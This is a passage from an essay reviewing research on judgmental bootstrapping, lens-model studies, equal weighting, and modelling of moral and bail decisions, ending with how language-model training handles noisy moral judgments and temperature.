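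Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined the algebra with results from many studies and concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions." He inferred that people with no criterion, or only a vague one, can apply it blindly and still be confident of an improvement. This claim matters for ethics, but the evidence for it had to come from tasks that had a criterion.

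*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined five decades of lens model studies, covering 259 tasks from 78 papers and almost 320,000 individual judgments. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and the average accuracy of their models, calculated as *G* · *R*ₑ, was 0.64. The models were more accurate than the judges in every category of task and judge examined. The average *C* was only 0.05.

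The next table applies the condition above to their averages and Goldberg's. The last column shows the value of *C* at which the judge would have matched the model.

| Judges | *G* | *R*ₑ | *R*ₛ | Actual *C* | *C* needed to match the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Typical psychologist (Goldberg) | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Average of 29 psychologists (Goldberg) | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
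| All tasks (Karelaia and Hogarth) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Novices (Karelaia and Hogarth) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Experts (Karelaia and Hogarth) | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Experts come much closer to matching their models than novices do. Multiplying the averages gives about 0.54 for a novice and 0.67 for the novice's model, compared with 0.48 for an expert and 0.50 for the expert's model. These figures are rough because a product of averages isn't the average of the products, but almost all of the gain seems to come from modelling non-experts. *C* was also higher when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves (0.13) than when researchers supplied them (0.03).

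The overall gain of 0.09 probably slightly overstates the models' advantage. About four fifths of the tasks were laboratory experiments, and where an experimental paper gave no value for *C*, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero. This is reasonable for an invented task whose outcome depends only on the listed cues and chance, but real cases have facts that nobody listed. Karelaia and Hogarth also calculated the models' accuracy from the equation instead of testing the models on new cases. However, *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that failing to correct for methodological artifacts makes bootstrapping look less successful than it is.

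Armstrong's smaller review includes only direct comparisons between experts and their models. The models were more accurate in eight of the eleven comparisons, tied in two and lost in one. One of the eight wins was first published as a loss. Robert Libby had asked 43 bank loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%. Goldberg later noticed that some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. When he rescaled them and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat their officers, up from 23%, which suggests that the officers' apparent insight had come largely from the way Libby entered the ratios.

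Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, also found that models beat human judges overall, with a larger advantage when the criterion was objective than when it was subjective or a test score. This is slightly discouraging for ethics, where any criterion is likely to be subjective.

### When the judge's rule is wrong

Bootstrapping did worse than the judges in only one of the eleven studies Armstrong reviewed. That study, from the Israeli army, was by far the largest, with 26,197 conscripts and 116 interviewers. The interviewers rated how likely conscripts were to succeed, and researchers compared the ratings with disciplinary offences, such as desertion, over the next three years. The interviewers' ratings correlated with the outcome at 0.230 and their models' predictions at 0.216. The interviewers had favoured independent-minded conscripts, though independence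 has no obvious connection with staying out of trouble, and the models applied the same preference consistently.

In the lens model equation, the gain from consistency is *G* · *R*ₑ · (1 − *R*ₛ). This gain shrinks as the judge's weights get worse and becomes a loss if *G* is negative. Armstrong gives the example of academic reviewers, who tend to be biased against surprising new findings. He suggests that researchers with such findings should hope for unreliable reviewers, because a perfectly consistent reviewer would always reject the paper.

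A model can at least make a bad rule visible. In 1917 Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop, and Henry Wallace drew on the results in a 1923 article on what goes on in a corn judge's mind. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a formula reproduced their ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the actual crop. The formula showed that the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear. They would have seemed very good to anyone who checked only their consistency.

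Among Goldberg's psychologists, consistency, measured by how well a formula predicted a psychologist's ratings, was also unrelated to accuracy. Karelaia and Hogarth did find a correlation of 0.42 between *R*ₛ and *G* across studies, so groups of judges who are more consistent also tend to weight the cues better. But this doesn't help much to identify the best judge within a particular group.

### Equal weights and random weights

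Goldberg thought that a model works because it separates a judge's sensible policy from the judge's inconsistency. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, agreed, writing in 1971 that a model picks up the valid principles that a judge follows poorly. If this fully explained the model's advantage, weights taken from an expert should work better than arbitrary weights.

Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, describes asking a research assistant to choose the weights at random. The assistant fixed only the sign of each weight, so that higher grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour, and used a random number for its size. The computer built 10,000 of these formulas for each of several prediction tasks. On average they did about as well as the models of the experts, and sometimes better. Dawes wrote that his earlier explanation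 had been wrong.

The table's average correlations with the true outcomes come from Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, published seven years later. For equal weights, he put all the cues on a common scale and then added them.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
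| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of ellipses, set by a hidden formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the judges and the models of the judges every time. In three of the four tasks that allowed the comparison, they also beat a regression fitted to the true outcomes and tested on new cases. Regression weights are unstable when there are few cases, and Dawes recommends having 15 or 20 cases per cue before trusting them over equal weights.

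Judges' weights clearly beat random weights only in the ellipse task, where the judges had practised on 180 ellipses a day for 11 days and learned the correct value after every guess. The students predicting grades had no such training, and the Oregon students' weights did worse than random ones. So in most of these tasks the gain came from applying a sensible formula consistently, and the judge's particular weights added little. People still had to decide which facts mattered and whether each counted for or against. Dawes thought experts were good at this but bad at combining the facts.

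Random weights do so well because weighted sums of the same cues tend to agree when their weights have the same signs. If two cues are uncorrelated, a formula that counts the first twice as heavily as the second has a correlation of 0.80 with one that does the reverse. If the cues have a correlation of 0.5, as school grades and test scores might, the correlation between the formulas rises to 0.93. Dawes calls this a flat maximum, since moving away from the best weights reduces accuracy very little at first.

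But the flat maximum depends on the cues not conflicting. If the two cues have a correlation of −0.5, the agreement between the formulas falls to 0.50. The cues usually conflict in hard moral cases, since a case in which every fact favours the same side is easy. The kidney patients were hard to choose between because one would gain more years and the other had waited longer and had a dependent. Dawes's result therefore gives less reason to think that weights don't matter in moral dilemmas than in student admissions. People also disagree about whether a moral fact counts for or against a choice, or whether a fact such as a patient's weight should count at all.

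Dawes describes a 1974 case in which values were at stake. The Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullets with hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping an attacker. Civil liberties groups objected that the new bullets caused worse injuries, and each side brought its own ballistics experts. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers which qualities they cared about and asked the experts only to rate each bullet on those qualities. The policymakers could not agree on how much each quality should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the qualities equally. The bullet with the highest total was better at stopping attackers than the standard one and less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders. The city council accepted it.

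This was a success for separating facts from values, but an easy test of equal weights. The winning bullet was better than the old one on every quality, so any set of positive weights would have ranked it higher. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet on every quality. Choosing among those eight would have depended on how much a police officer's safety should count against that of a suspect or bystander, and equal weights are one contestable answer.

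### The broken leg

A formula cannot use a fact it has no cue for. Meehl called such facts "broken leg cues." In Armstrong's example, a formula based on past results might favour a racehorse that has just broken its leg, while anyone looking at the horse would know not to bet on it. This is the strongest reason for keeping a human judge involved, and most people who dislike formulas have a story like this.

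The importance of the objection depends on how often such facts turn up and how well people recognise them. Suppose a formula is right in 70% of ordinary cases, and that in 2 cases out of every 100 a decisive fact makes it wrong. A judge who overrules the formula in exactly those 2 cases gains 2 right answers. But if the judge also sees something special in 10 ordinary cases and overrules the formula there, 7 right answers become wrong and 3 wrong ones become right, leaving the judge with 2 fewer right answers than the formula alone. Overruling improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the judge overrules.

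People do not seem to be very good at improving on a formula's predictions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, review studies in which researchers gave people a formula's prediction and let them adjust it. In one, psychologists given a simple rule for telling psychotic from neurotic patients were less accurate than the rule. In another, researchers told participants that the baseball player from the higher-placed team had won a "most valuable player" award 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball used the rule less and did worse than people who knew little, and both groups did worse than the rule. Dawes and colleagues concede that such studies cover only a few kinds of decision.

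Formulas have also outperformed human judges who had more information. In Pennsylvania, officials interviewed prisoners and rated their prospects on parole. None of the ratings correlated above 0.06 with what the parolees did over the next year. A formula based on the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached 0.22, though it used nothing from the interview. However, the parole board refused parole to about 15% of the prisoners, so the study could not show whether the interviewers were right about those prisoners.

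The admissions committee in Dawes's department at Oregon had agreed to reject automatically any applicant whose grades and test scores fell below a certain level. For a year, Dawes secretly sent the committee low-scoring applicants who seemed to have some special strength. None of his colleagues noticed, and none of these applicants got a rating high enough to have a chance of admission, because for every low scorer with an unusual talent there was a high scorer with a comparable one. The committee therefore would not have wanted to make exceptions, though the test could not show how these applicants would have done if admitted.

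The cases Dawes and colleagues found in which experts predicted better than formulas came mainly from medicine. In one study, a critical care specialist who had examined the patients and taken their histories predicted outcomes better than a standard scoring system. The specialist had information that the system lacked. A later version of the system did better than doctors' judgments. Dawes and colleagues recommend adding clinicians' observations to the formula, even if these are only overall impressions, and checking whether they improve the predictions.

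Armstrong says that no researcher has found broken legs, the rare but decisive facts that a formula leaves out, to be a serious problem. For predictions of grades or loan defaults, he is probably right. But the studies measure average accuracy, so a rare mistake hardly affects the result, however bad it is. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge a related limitation: the lens model penalises errors by their squared size, regardless of direction. A formula that agrees with thoughtful people in 99 cases and recommends something monstrous in the hundredth would score very well.

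Moral judgments often depend on facts that nobody would think to list in advance. A formula that considers only the importance of a promise and the harm to the other person would condemn someone who broke the promise because an ambulance was taking them to hospital. A language model reads the whole story, so it can in principle take account of such an excuse, but irrelevant details such as the weather may also sway its verdict.

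## Modelling a moral judge when there is no answer key

Goldberg could tell that his formulas beat the psychologists because hospitals had already diagnosed the patients. Nobody has a list of which kidney patients should have received a transplant. A researcher studying moral verdicts can therefore calculate only one of the lens model's four quantities, the judge's consistency (*R*ₛ), which depends on the cues and the verdicts. The other three depend on the true outcome. So the researcher can see how much inconsistency a model removes, but not whether the judge's weights were worth keeping.

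The judge's own verdict on reflection can partly substitute for an answer key. A person answers quickly, then returns to the case with more time and better information, and the model scores a point if it predicted the second answer. This tests whether the model removes what the person would call a slip, but not whether the person's considered view is right. Reflection also does not always remove irrelevant influences. For example, making philosophers stop and think did not reduce how much the order of the cases affected their verdicts.

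Cases on which nearly everyone agrees help to catch monstrous answers. If a model refuses a kidney to a patient whom 99% of people would choose, it has probably missed something. But these cases can't show that the model improves on people, because people's judgments of them contain almost no noise to remove. People could also agree because they share a prejudice.

A researcher can also ask the same person more questions than are needed to fit the model and hold back some of the answers, including answers to repeated questions. If the model predicts the held-back answers well, that shows it has captured how the person makes moral judgments, whether or not those judgments are good.

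In a few areas the law sets a goal for officials, so researchers can score their decisions against a real outcome. Bail is the best-studied example. A better score means that a decision serves the law's goal, but it doesn't show whether that goal is right.

### From choices to weights

Keswani and colleagues described each kidney patient by eight facts: child dependents, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, weekly working hours after the transplant, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, and the chance of rejecting the organ. To model one person's choices, they used a rule that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

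ln(*P*(A) / *P*(B)) = Σ *β*ꜰ · (*A*ꜰ − *B*ꜰ)

Here *P*(A) is the probability that the person chooses patient A, *A*ꜰ and *B*ꜰ are the two patients' values on fact *F*, and *β*ꜰ is the weight the person gives to that fact. The right-hand side is the difference between the two patients' total scores. Logistic regression finds the weights that make the person's recorded choices as probable as possible.

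Suppose that a participant judging the pair from Boerstler and colleagues' study gives 0.10 points for each year of life gained, 0.70 for each dependent and 0.25 for each year of waiting, and ignores everything else. Patient A, who would gain 10 years, has one dependent and has waited five years, scores 1.00 + 0.70 + 1.25 = 2.95. Patient B, who would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three years, scores 2.75. The gap is 0.20, so the participant chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(−0.20)), or 55%. If A had waited eight years, the gap would be 0.95 and the probability 72%.

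Doubling every weight would leave A ahead of B but raise the probability of choosing A from 55% to 60%. The ratios between the weights therefore describe the person's policy, and their overall size describes how consistently the person applies it. A bootstrapped version of the person keeps the ratios but always picks the option with the higher score. This is equivalent to lowering a language model's temperature to zero, since dividing all the weights by *T* changes the probabilities exactly as temperature *T* does.

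The rule assumes that the person has one fixed set of weights, so it counts any variation that the scores don't explain as noise, including a considered change of mind.

A weighted sum also misses moral reasoning in which one fact changes how much another matters. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) give the example that many people see having many children as a reason to give a patient the kidney, unless the patient has been convicted of child abuse. A researcher can add a term for that combination, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of facts.

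Small errors in the weights may not matter much in practice. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) describes a procedure in which people first say which facts may count (most rejected race) and then choose between patients. The resulting weights only break ties between plans that achieve the same, maximum number of transplants. Their exact values had little effect beyond the ranking of patients they implied. But for patients who were hard to match because of their blood type and donor, the chance of getting a kidney depended considerably on their place in that ranking.

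### The ceiling on accuracy

No model can perfectly predict a person's answers if they vary at random. Researchers call the best achievable score the noise ceiling, which *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) defines as the performance that the true, data-generating model would reach.

Suppose a person gives their usual answer to each contested case 85% of the time, close to the figure for the contested kidney pairs, and departs from it at random. A model that always gives the usual answer will match the person 85% of the time, and no model can do better without knowing in advance when the person will depart from it. The person's own previous answer would match only 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), as would the answer of a model that departed from the usual answer at random as often as the person does.

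If "85%" meant that two answers match 85% of the time, the usual answer would make up about 92% of answers, so the ceiling would also be about 92%. The ceiling also depends on the mix of cases. If half the cases are easy, at 99%, and half are hard, at 86%, the ceiling is 92.5%, so a high overall score may be weak evidence of performance on the hard cases.

Now suppose the model gives the person's usual answer in a share *q* of cases. It scores a point when it gives the usual answer and the person does too, or when both depart from it, so its measured accuracy is

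0.85*q* + 0.15(1 − *q*) = 0.15 + 0.70*q*

| Model gives the person's usual answer (*q*) | Measured accuracy | When model and person disagree, how often the model has the usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 64% | 29% |
| 85% | 74.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 77% |
| 100% | 85% | 100% |

A model that scores only 78% still matches the person's usual answer nine times in ten. The row for 85% marks the point where the model becomes a better guide to the person's settled view than one of the person's own answers. A researcher can find this point without any moral criterion, by checking whether the model predicts the person's held-back answers better than their earlier answers do. The calculation assumes that the person is equally inconsistent on every case and that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the person's. Real models probably err most on close calls, where people also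 waver most, so the figures are only approximate.

Estimating the ceiling from a few repeats tends to set it too high. Suppose a participant answered by tossing a coin in three of Keswani and colleagues' sessions, where each repeated case appears twice per session. On average, they would give their more common answer to a case 66% of the time, although nobody can predict a coin toss more than 50% of the time. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) handles a similar problem by calculating two bounds. Ten people judged the same sentences, and the lower bound comes from predicting each person's choice by a majority vote of the other nine. The upper bound includes the person's own choice in the vote. The same method works for ten answers from one person, and for the coin-tosser the lower bound would average 50%.

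A model can achieve consistency more easily than accuracy. A later version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports on simulations of 200 people, which the language model Claude Opus 5.5 produced from interviews with them. Two runs of the simulation gave the same answer to 96% of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American attitude survey. The people gave the same answer to 80% when asked two weeks apart. In economic games, the figures were 89% for the simulations and 53% for the people. These figures measure only how consistent each simulation is with itself, so a simulation that had misread someone could score just as well.

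### Noise or a change of view

Keswani and colleagues investigated why their 404 participants' answers changed. They fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers in each session, then measured how closely that person's models agreed across sessions. They split the participants at the median on this agreement, and again on how steady their repeated answers were. The steadier half on both measures included 147 people, and the less steady half on both included 153. Another 49 had steadier answers but models that agreed less, and 55 had less steady answers but models that agreed more.

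People with steady answers relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. The 55 people whose answers varied but whose models stayed consistent kept using many facts in much the same way, which looks like a fixed policy applied with some noise. The 153 who were unsteady on both measures made the largest changes to how they weighted the facts, and they answered faster than the 55.

Keswani and colleagues report that the total shift in weights for these 153 people rose strongly over the sessions (a correlation of 0.74), but this does not show that their moral views were changing. The measure adds up squared changes from one session to the next, so it cannot fall. Eight weights fitted to 60 inconsistent answers would also move between sessions even if the person's values stayed the same.

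The models' predictions give better evidence of change over time. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its error rate for the 153 participants rose with the number of questions since training in three out of four tests. Constant random noise would produce a constant error rate, so something changed. The participants may have come to care about different things, or they may have become more careless during the study.

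Keswani and colleagues also argue that the instability is not just random, because people wavered more on cases they found hard and when they used more facts. But, as in the smaller kidney study, wavering more on close calls also fits a fixed policy applied with some noise.

Models fitted to each individual had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 than for the 147. Part of this gap must come from the lower ceiling on accuracy, since nobody can predict erratic answers well. GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers trained on half of everyone's answers, had a gap of only 5 points. But it made more errors than the individual models for every group, which suggests that a model of the population predicts people's answers less well than a model of each person.

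Choosing the right model depends on why the answers changed. A participant who went from weighing six facts to weighing two may have got tired of reading, in which case the early answers are the better guide. Or making choices may have helped them work out what they cared about, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues mention training methods that give recent choices more weight and others that discount noisy ones, and note that each suits a different cause. Since the cause cannot be determined from choices alone, they want researchers to ask people for their reasons. People's explanations may be wrong, but they would at least help distinguish someone who remembers reconsidering from someone who is surprised to have given two answers.

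### Bail and the predicted judge

Under New York state law, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial was supposed to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017). They trained a program to predict missed court dates from the defendants' records. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants the program rated in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court.

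They then trained a second program to predict the judges' decisions from the defendants' records, without data on who later missed court. This "predicted judge" ranked defendants by how likely a judge was to jail them. If real judges made good use of information missing from the records, such as a defendant's manner in court, they should have done better than the predicted judge.

A fair comparison is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore started with defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released, and whose later behaviour was on record. They calculated what would have happened if the predicted judge had jailed some of these defendants too, and compared the result with those of stricter judges. The comparison works because cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges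 heard similar cases.

The next most lenient fifth of judges jailed an extra 6.6% of defendants and reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. The predicted judge would have achieved the same reduction by jailing an extra 4.7%. If it had jailed as many extra people as the real judges did, it would have reduced missed court dates by 13.4%. This was about half the improvement available from ranking defendants by predicted risk.

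The predicted judge might have outperformed real judges only because it averaged many of them, as the average of Goldberg's 29 psychologists beat the typical psychologist. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore built separate models of individual judges who had heard at least 5,000 cases, and each model also outperformed real judges. They conclude that whatever made judges depart from their predicted decisions, whether mood or a defendant's appearance, added noise on average. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, interprets the result similarly and adds that judges give too much weight to information that stands out.

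The qualification "on average" matters because a few judges may make good use of what they see. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked whether judges who override an algorithm's bail recommendations are adding private information or making mistakes. They found that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the overrides were no better than random. The overrides of the remaining 10% or so did not lower accuracy.

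The judges may also have been pursuing other goals, such as preventing violence, treating racial groups equally or keeping a parent at home. Kleinberg and colleagues tested some of these possibilities for the program that predicts risk, though not for the predicted judge. At the judges' own release rate, the program would have reduced re-arrests for violent crime by 15%, although they had trained it only on missed court dates. Black and Hispanic people would have made up about the same share of those jailed (90.1%, compared with 88.9% under the judges), and requiring the program to match the judges' figures barely worsened its performance.

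Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on jobs or families, so they turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which half of 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted risk. These judges' decisions moved towards the guidelines. They take this as a sign that the judges had not been deciding as well as they could by their own standards. But judges may follow official guidelines just because they are official.

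Bail decisions provide the best evidence that a model of a judge can beat the judge at a task with moral stakes. They can do so because the law had already settled the moral question of what those decisions should aim for. We cannot learn from missed court dates whether it is fair to jail people for what they might do, or how many people a city should jail to prevent one missed hearing.

### Models as moral advisers

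Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to use models of people's choices to give advice. They describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney, with no time to review the charts. Suppose the surgeon had judged hundreds of such conflicts before and a program had learned to predict those judgments. If its prediction matched the surgeon's choice that night, the surgeon could be more confident. If the two differed, the surgeon would have a reason to stop and think, or to ask a colleague.

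The program should predict what Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call corrected judgments, the judgments people would make if they were not ignorant, confused or biased. The idea comes partly from Thurgood Marshall, a Supreme Court justice who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. People already appeal to ignorance and bias when they criticise each other's moral views, so correcting for them holds people to a standard they accept.

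Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's method starts by asking the public and doctors which facts about patients should and should not count. In preliminary surveys, the vast majority excluded race, gender, religion, wealth and several other facts. Most wanted smoking and drug or alcohol abuse to count, and people disagreed about criminal records and dependents. Researchers then clarify the list, check it with new participants, and ask people to choose between patients when some facts favour one patient and some favour the other. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg prefer this to asking for weights directly, because people seem better at naming relevant facts than at reporting how much each should count.

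The corrections come from further experiments. To estimate the effect of ignorance, researchers give some participants more information and see how their choices change. To detect confusion, they vary the number of facts participants see about each patient. If a participant gives a fact great weight only when there are nine facts to read, the participant may be confused, or the extra facts may rightly have changed how much that fact matters. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that these two explanations are hard to tell apart.

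Leaving race out of the model does not fully remove racial bias either, because other facts, such as postcodes, can stand in for it. Researchers still need data on race to find such effects, because they must compare how often otherwise similar black and white patients receive a kidney. Bias that people don't recognise as bias is harder to deal with, since the method takes its list of forbidden facts from the same public whose judgments it is meant to correct.

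The earlier calculation of the ceiling implies that such an adviser must give the surgeon's usual answer more often than the surgeon does. Otherwise, when the two disagree, the program's answer is no more likely than the surgeon's to match the surgeon's settled view. If the surgeon gives the usual answer 85% of the time and the program 80%, the program would be wrong about the surgeon's view in most disagreements. A surgeon woken at 3 a.m. is probably less consistent than that, so the program has a lower rate to beat. But a program given only the listed facts may lack the one that decided the case.

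Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the program's output as evidence about what is right and leave the decision to the doctor. Some critics fear that people who rely on such a program will lose the skill of judging for themselves and fail to notice its mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that these dangers are exaggerated and that the benefit of fewer moral mistakes would outweigh them, but they give no evidence for either claim.

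*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) begins with a person's principles instead of their choices. Someone who cares about animal welfare would tell the software so, and it would find a suitable restaurant. People who can't state their principles would answer questions about situations, and the software would work out rules from their answers. The philosopher Roderick Firth had proposed that to call an act wrong is to say how an ideal observer would react to it. His observer knows every non-moral fact, can keep them all in mind at once, has no personal stake, is free of emotion, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. The adviser would approximate most of these traits. It would be consistent in the simple sense that the same principles and facts would always lead to the same advice.

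Unlike Firth's observer, the adviser would tell users only what follows from their own principles, so a psychopath would get advice based on a psychopath's principles. Giubilini and Savulescu would have experts add basic limits, such as never recommending killing or stealing. They accept that this would make the software unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified, and say that users could ignore it then. This reply is reasonable for choosing restaurants but less reassuring for a surgeon or a judge, whose hardest decisions are often the exceptional ones.

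Others object that moral judgment needs emotion. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that emotions mostly serve as quick substitutes for calculation and as a way of noticing what matters, and that software could do both jobs better. They concede that software could not supply the feeling of approval that, on some philosophical views, constitutes accepting a moral judgment.

Giubilini and Savulescu also discuss what philosophers call the bootstrapping problem, which is unrelated to judgmental bootstrapping. If people use their own moral standards to improve those standards, they cannot independently check whether the result is better. Giubilini and Savulescu admit that their adviser does not solve this, because users would assess its advice by the principles they had given it. They think it would still help, because surprising advice would make people reconsider both their principles and their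 reactions to particular cases. In their example, the software advises a person with utilitarian principles to give half of their income to charity, and the person decides to give a third. That decision might reflect a more considered moral view or self-interest, and the procedure provides no way to tell which.

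## What imitation training does with noisy moral judgments

An adviser fitted to one surgeon's past choices has to remove only that surgeon's inconsistency. A language model learns from text in which many people give moral verdicts, and whether it removes their inconsistency depends on how developers train it and how it picks its answers afterwards.

In the first stage of training, the model gives a probability to every possible next token and receives a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token the writer actually used. Suppose the training text contains the same moral question many times, and the answer is "wrong" 55% of the time and "not wrong" 45% of the time. If the model gives "wrong" the probability *p*, its average penalty is

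−0.55 · ln(*p*) − 0.45 · ln(1 − *p*)

The average penalty is smallest when 0.55/*p* = 0.45/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.55 and a penalty of 0.69. A model that was 99% sure of the majority answer would have an average penalty of 2.08, because its penalty would be large whenever a writer disagreed. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the general result that this penalty, called cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Training a model to predict text therefore keeps the noise in the data.

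Imitation training also mixes the noise in each person's judgments with disagreement between people. Perhaps 55 people in 100 always say "wrong" and the other 45 never do, or perhaps all 100 say "wrong" 55% of the time. The text looks the same either way, so the model learns the same 55%, unless something in the text shows who is writing.

People rarely answer in one word, so the matching has to work for whole sentences too. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. In models trained only to predict text, the most common answer was right about as often as it came up. They argue that a model that gives an answer 70% of the time when it is right only 60% of the time could reduce its training loss with a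 simple adjustment, and that training usually finds such adjustments. Their questions had known answers, so for ethics the result only suggests that a model's verdicts will come up about as often as they do in what people write. The result is also an average over many questions, so a model can match well overall and still be far off on any one question.

### Learning from unreliable teachers

*Transcendence* proves that a model that reproduces the spread of its sources' answers cannot, on average, outscore the best source. At temperature 1, the model's expected score is the average of its sources' scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them. To beat its best source, the model has to choose its answers differently, for example by always taking the most probable one.

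That step can remove a large amount of error. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and deliberately made some of the training labels wrong. With correct labels the network misread 1.01% of new digits. With half of the labels wrong it misread 2.29%, and with 80% wrong it misread only 8.23%. Even with 80% wrong, the right label was the most common one for each kind of digit, at 20%, while each of the nine wrong labels had about 9%. Guan and colleagues stress that this works only if the errors are random. If the labellers had always written "7" for a certain kind of "1", the network would have learned to do the same.

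Networks can also learn the random errors if training goes on too long. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) reports that networks fit correct labels much faster than wrong ones, so stopping early filters out much of the noise. But *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) cites experiments in which networks memorised even random labels and then did badly on new cases.

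The chess experiment in *Transcendence* shows a limit to this improvement. The researchers trained each model on online games by players up to a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Lowering the temperature raised the share of the first model's moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice from 23% to 30%. But the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, whereas a 1500-rated player is not a noisy version of a 2000-rated one. The stronger players' moves also varied less, so a vote had less variation to cancel.

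*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* makes a similar point with invented facts. A model trained on 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts, got over 80% of them right at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it did about as well as a single expert. The researchers generated the experts' mistakes independently, but they acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions. Writers who share a moral prejudice also make correlated mistakes.

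Delphi, a system that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, was an early attempt to train a model on moral labels. Its developers collected 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations from paid online workers and kept the workers' verdicts "as is", according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that Delphi's verdicts on new situations matched the workers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples. This doesn't show that Delphi judged better than the workers, because correcting a worker's mistaken label would have counted as an error.

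Delphi also kept some of the workers' prejudices. Jiang and colleagues gave it about 8,000 statements that people of some group have some human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". It rejected 1.3% overall, but about 6% of those concerning economic groups, mainly the poor and the homeless. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Part of this drop may reflect a real difference in meaning, since "have" can be read as a claim about how the world is. The developers presented Delphi as a description of what people think, but *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that any system giving moral verdicts also creates and reinforces norms.

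### How a ten-point framing effect becomes a reversal

A model keeps a given kind of variation mainly when the prompt contains its cause. The prompt usually has no sign of a person's bad mood, so the effect of the mood is averaged into the 55%. But the prompt does include the wording of the question. If people answer differently under two wordings, a model that gave both the same probability would have a higher penalty than necessary, so it learns to reproduce the difference.

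Suppose 55% of people say "wrong" under one wording and 45% under another that describes the same facts, and the model has learned both figures exactly. At temperature 1, two answers to the first wording match with probability 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%. An answer to the first wording matches an answer to the second with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 49.5%. The framing effect is barely visible because the model contradicts itself about half the time even when the wording stays the same. The table shows what happens as the temperature falls.

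| Temperature | "Wrong" under the first wording | "Wrong" under the second wording | Same answer when one wording is repeated | Same answer across the two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 52% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% | 61% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 79% | 21% |
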